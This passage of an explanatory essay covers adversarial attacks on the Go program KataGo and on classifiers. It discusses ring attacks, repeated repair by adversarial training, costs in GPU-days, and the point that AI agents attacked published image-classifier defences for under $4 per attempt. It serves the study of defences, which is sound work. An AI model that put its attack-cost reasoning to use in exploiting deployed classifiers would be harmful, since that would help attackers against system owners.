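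The real number of variations is much larger, and Wu describes something similar with KataGo. It now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because he and others have added so many examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, since some unusual combination can always cause another failure. People seem to need only a few examples to understand the idea.

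A classifier's success against the attacks used to repair it is therefore like accuracy on its training data. A fair test needs attacks that played no part in the repair. Someone must also adapt attacks to the repaired model, as Tseng and colleagues did, because an old attack that stops working may need only a small change to succeed again. Retraining can also introduce new adversarial bugs, which are errors specific to one set of weights.

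KataGo's developers continue to repair it this way. In *go lives*, a 2026 interview, Lantz says players still report positions that KataGo misjudges so that the developers can train on them. KataGo has also adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes the new network as significantly stronger, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights, in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. That is an improvement in ordinary play, where Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also strong.

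### Is raising the attacker's cost enough?

A repair can be worthwhile without stopping every attack. Google's goal in defending Gmail, for example, was only to stop the file-type classifier from being the weakest part of the system. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make KataGo take too much computing to exploit, because after the first repair their attacker needed more computing for each gain in its win rate.

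The nine-round experiment gives this view some support. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the defending system searched with 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096, and further training had stopped improving the attacker. The owner could therefore get a good deal of protection from that attacker by allowing the system more search.

The final attacker used 26% as much computing as the program it attacked, but most of the program's computing went into learning to play Go rather than into repairs. The nine attacks took 5,114 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work for one graphics processor), about 18 times the 282 GPU-days that the nine repairs took. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project page, calls it a positive sign that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy.

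The first attacker may pay most of the cost of developing an attack. Tseng and colleagues adapted an earlier ring attack to the May 2024 version of the Go program KataGo in 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the computing used to train that version. At an assumed $25 per GPU-day, this would cost about $7,300. If the attack wins 56% of games, the attacker recovers the cost after about 1,300 games when each win is worth $10, or 14 games when each win is worth $1,000. Anyone who learns the strategy by watching pays almost nothing. A human expert was able to copy several of the attacks on the repaired programs.

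Attacks on classifiers may also take less computation than the Go results suggest. An attacker with a classifier's weights can follow the gradient, which takes much less computation than training a second program. When Carlini and colleagues had AI agents attack published defences for image classifiers, each attempt cost less than $4, although most failed. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, so we shouldn't assume that every repaired classifier will fail as easily.

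Tseng and colleagues suggest training on many more attacks, or finding training methods that generalize better from a few. The resources needed to produce attacks limited how many rounds they could run, so more efficient attack methods would help owners repair their systems. These methods would also help attackers, unless owners used them first.

The case for relying on the effort an attack takes is strongest when the owner can see attacks and respond quickly. These experiments gave the attacker a fixed program to practise against for as long as it needed. An owner who runs the classifier on their own servers could update it while the attacker practises. Because a repair takes much less effort than a new attack, the owner could make each attack useful for only a short time. This works less well for a product like Cylance's, because an attacker can practise unseen on their own copy. It also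 helps little when a single success does the damage, because the owner learns what to repair only afterwards.
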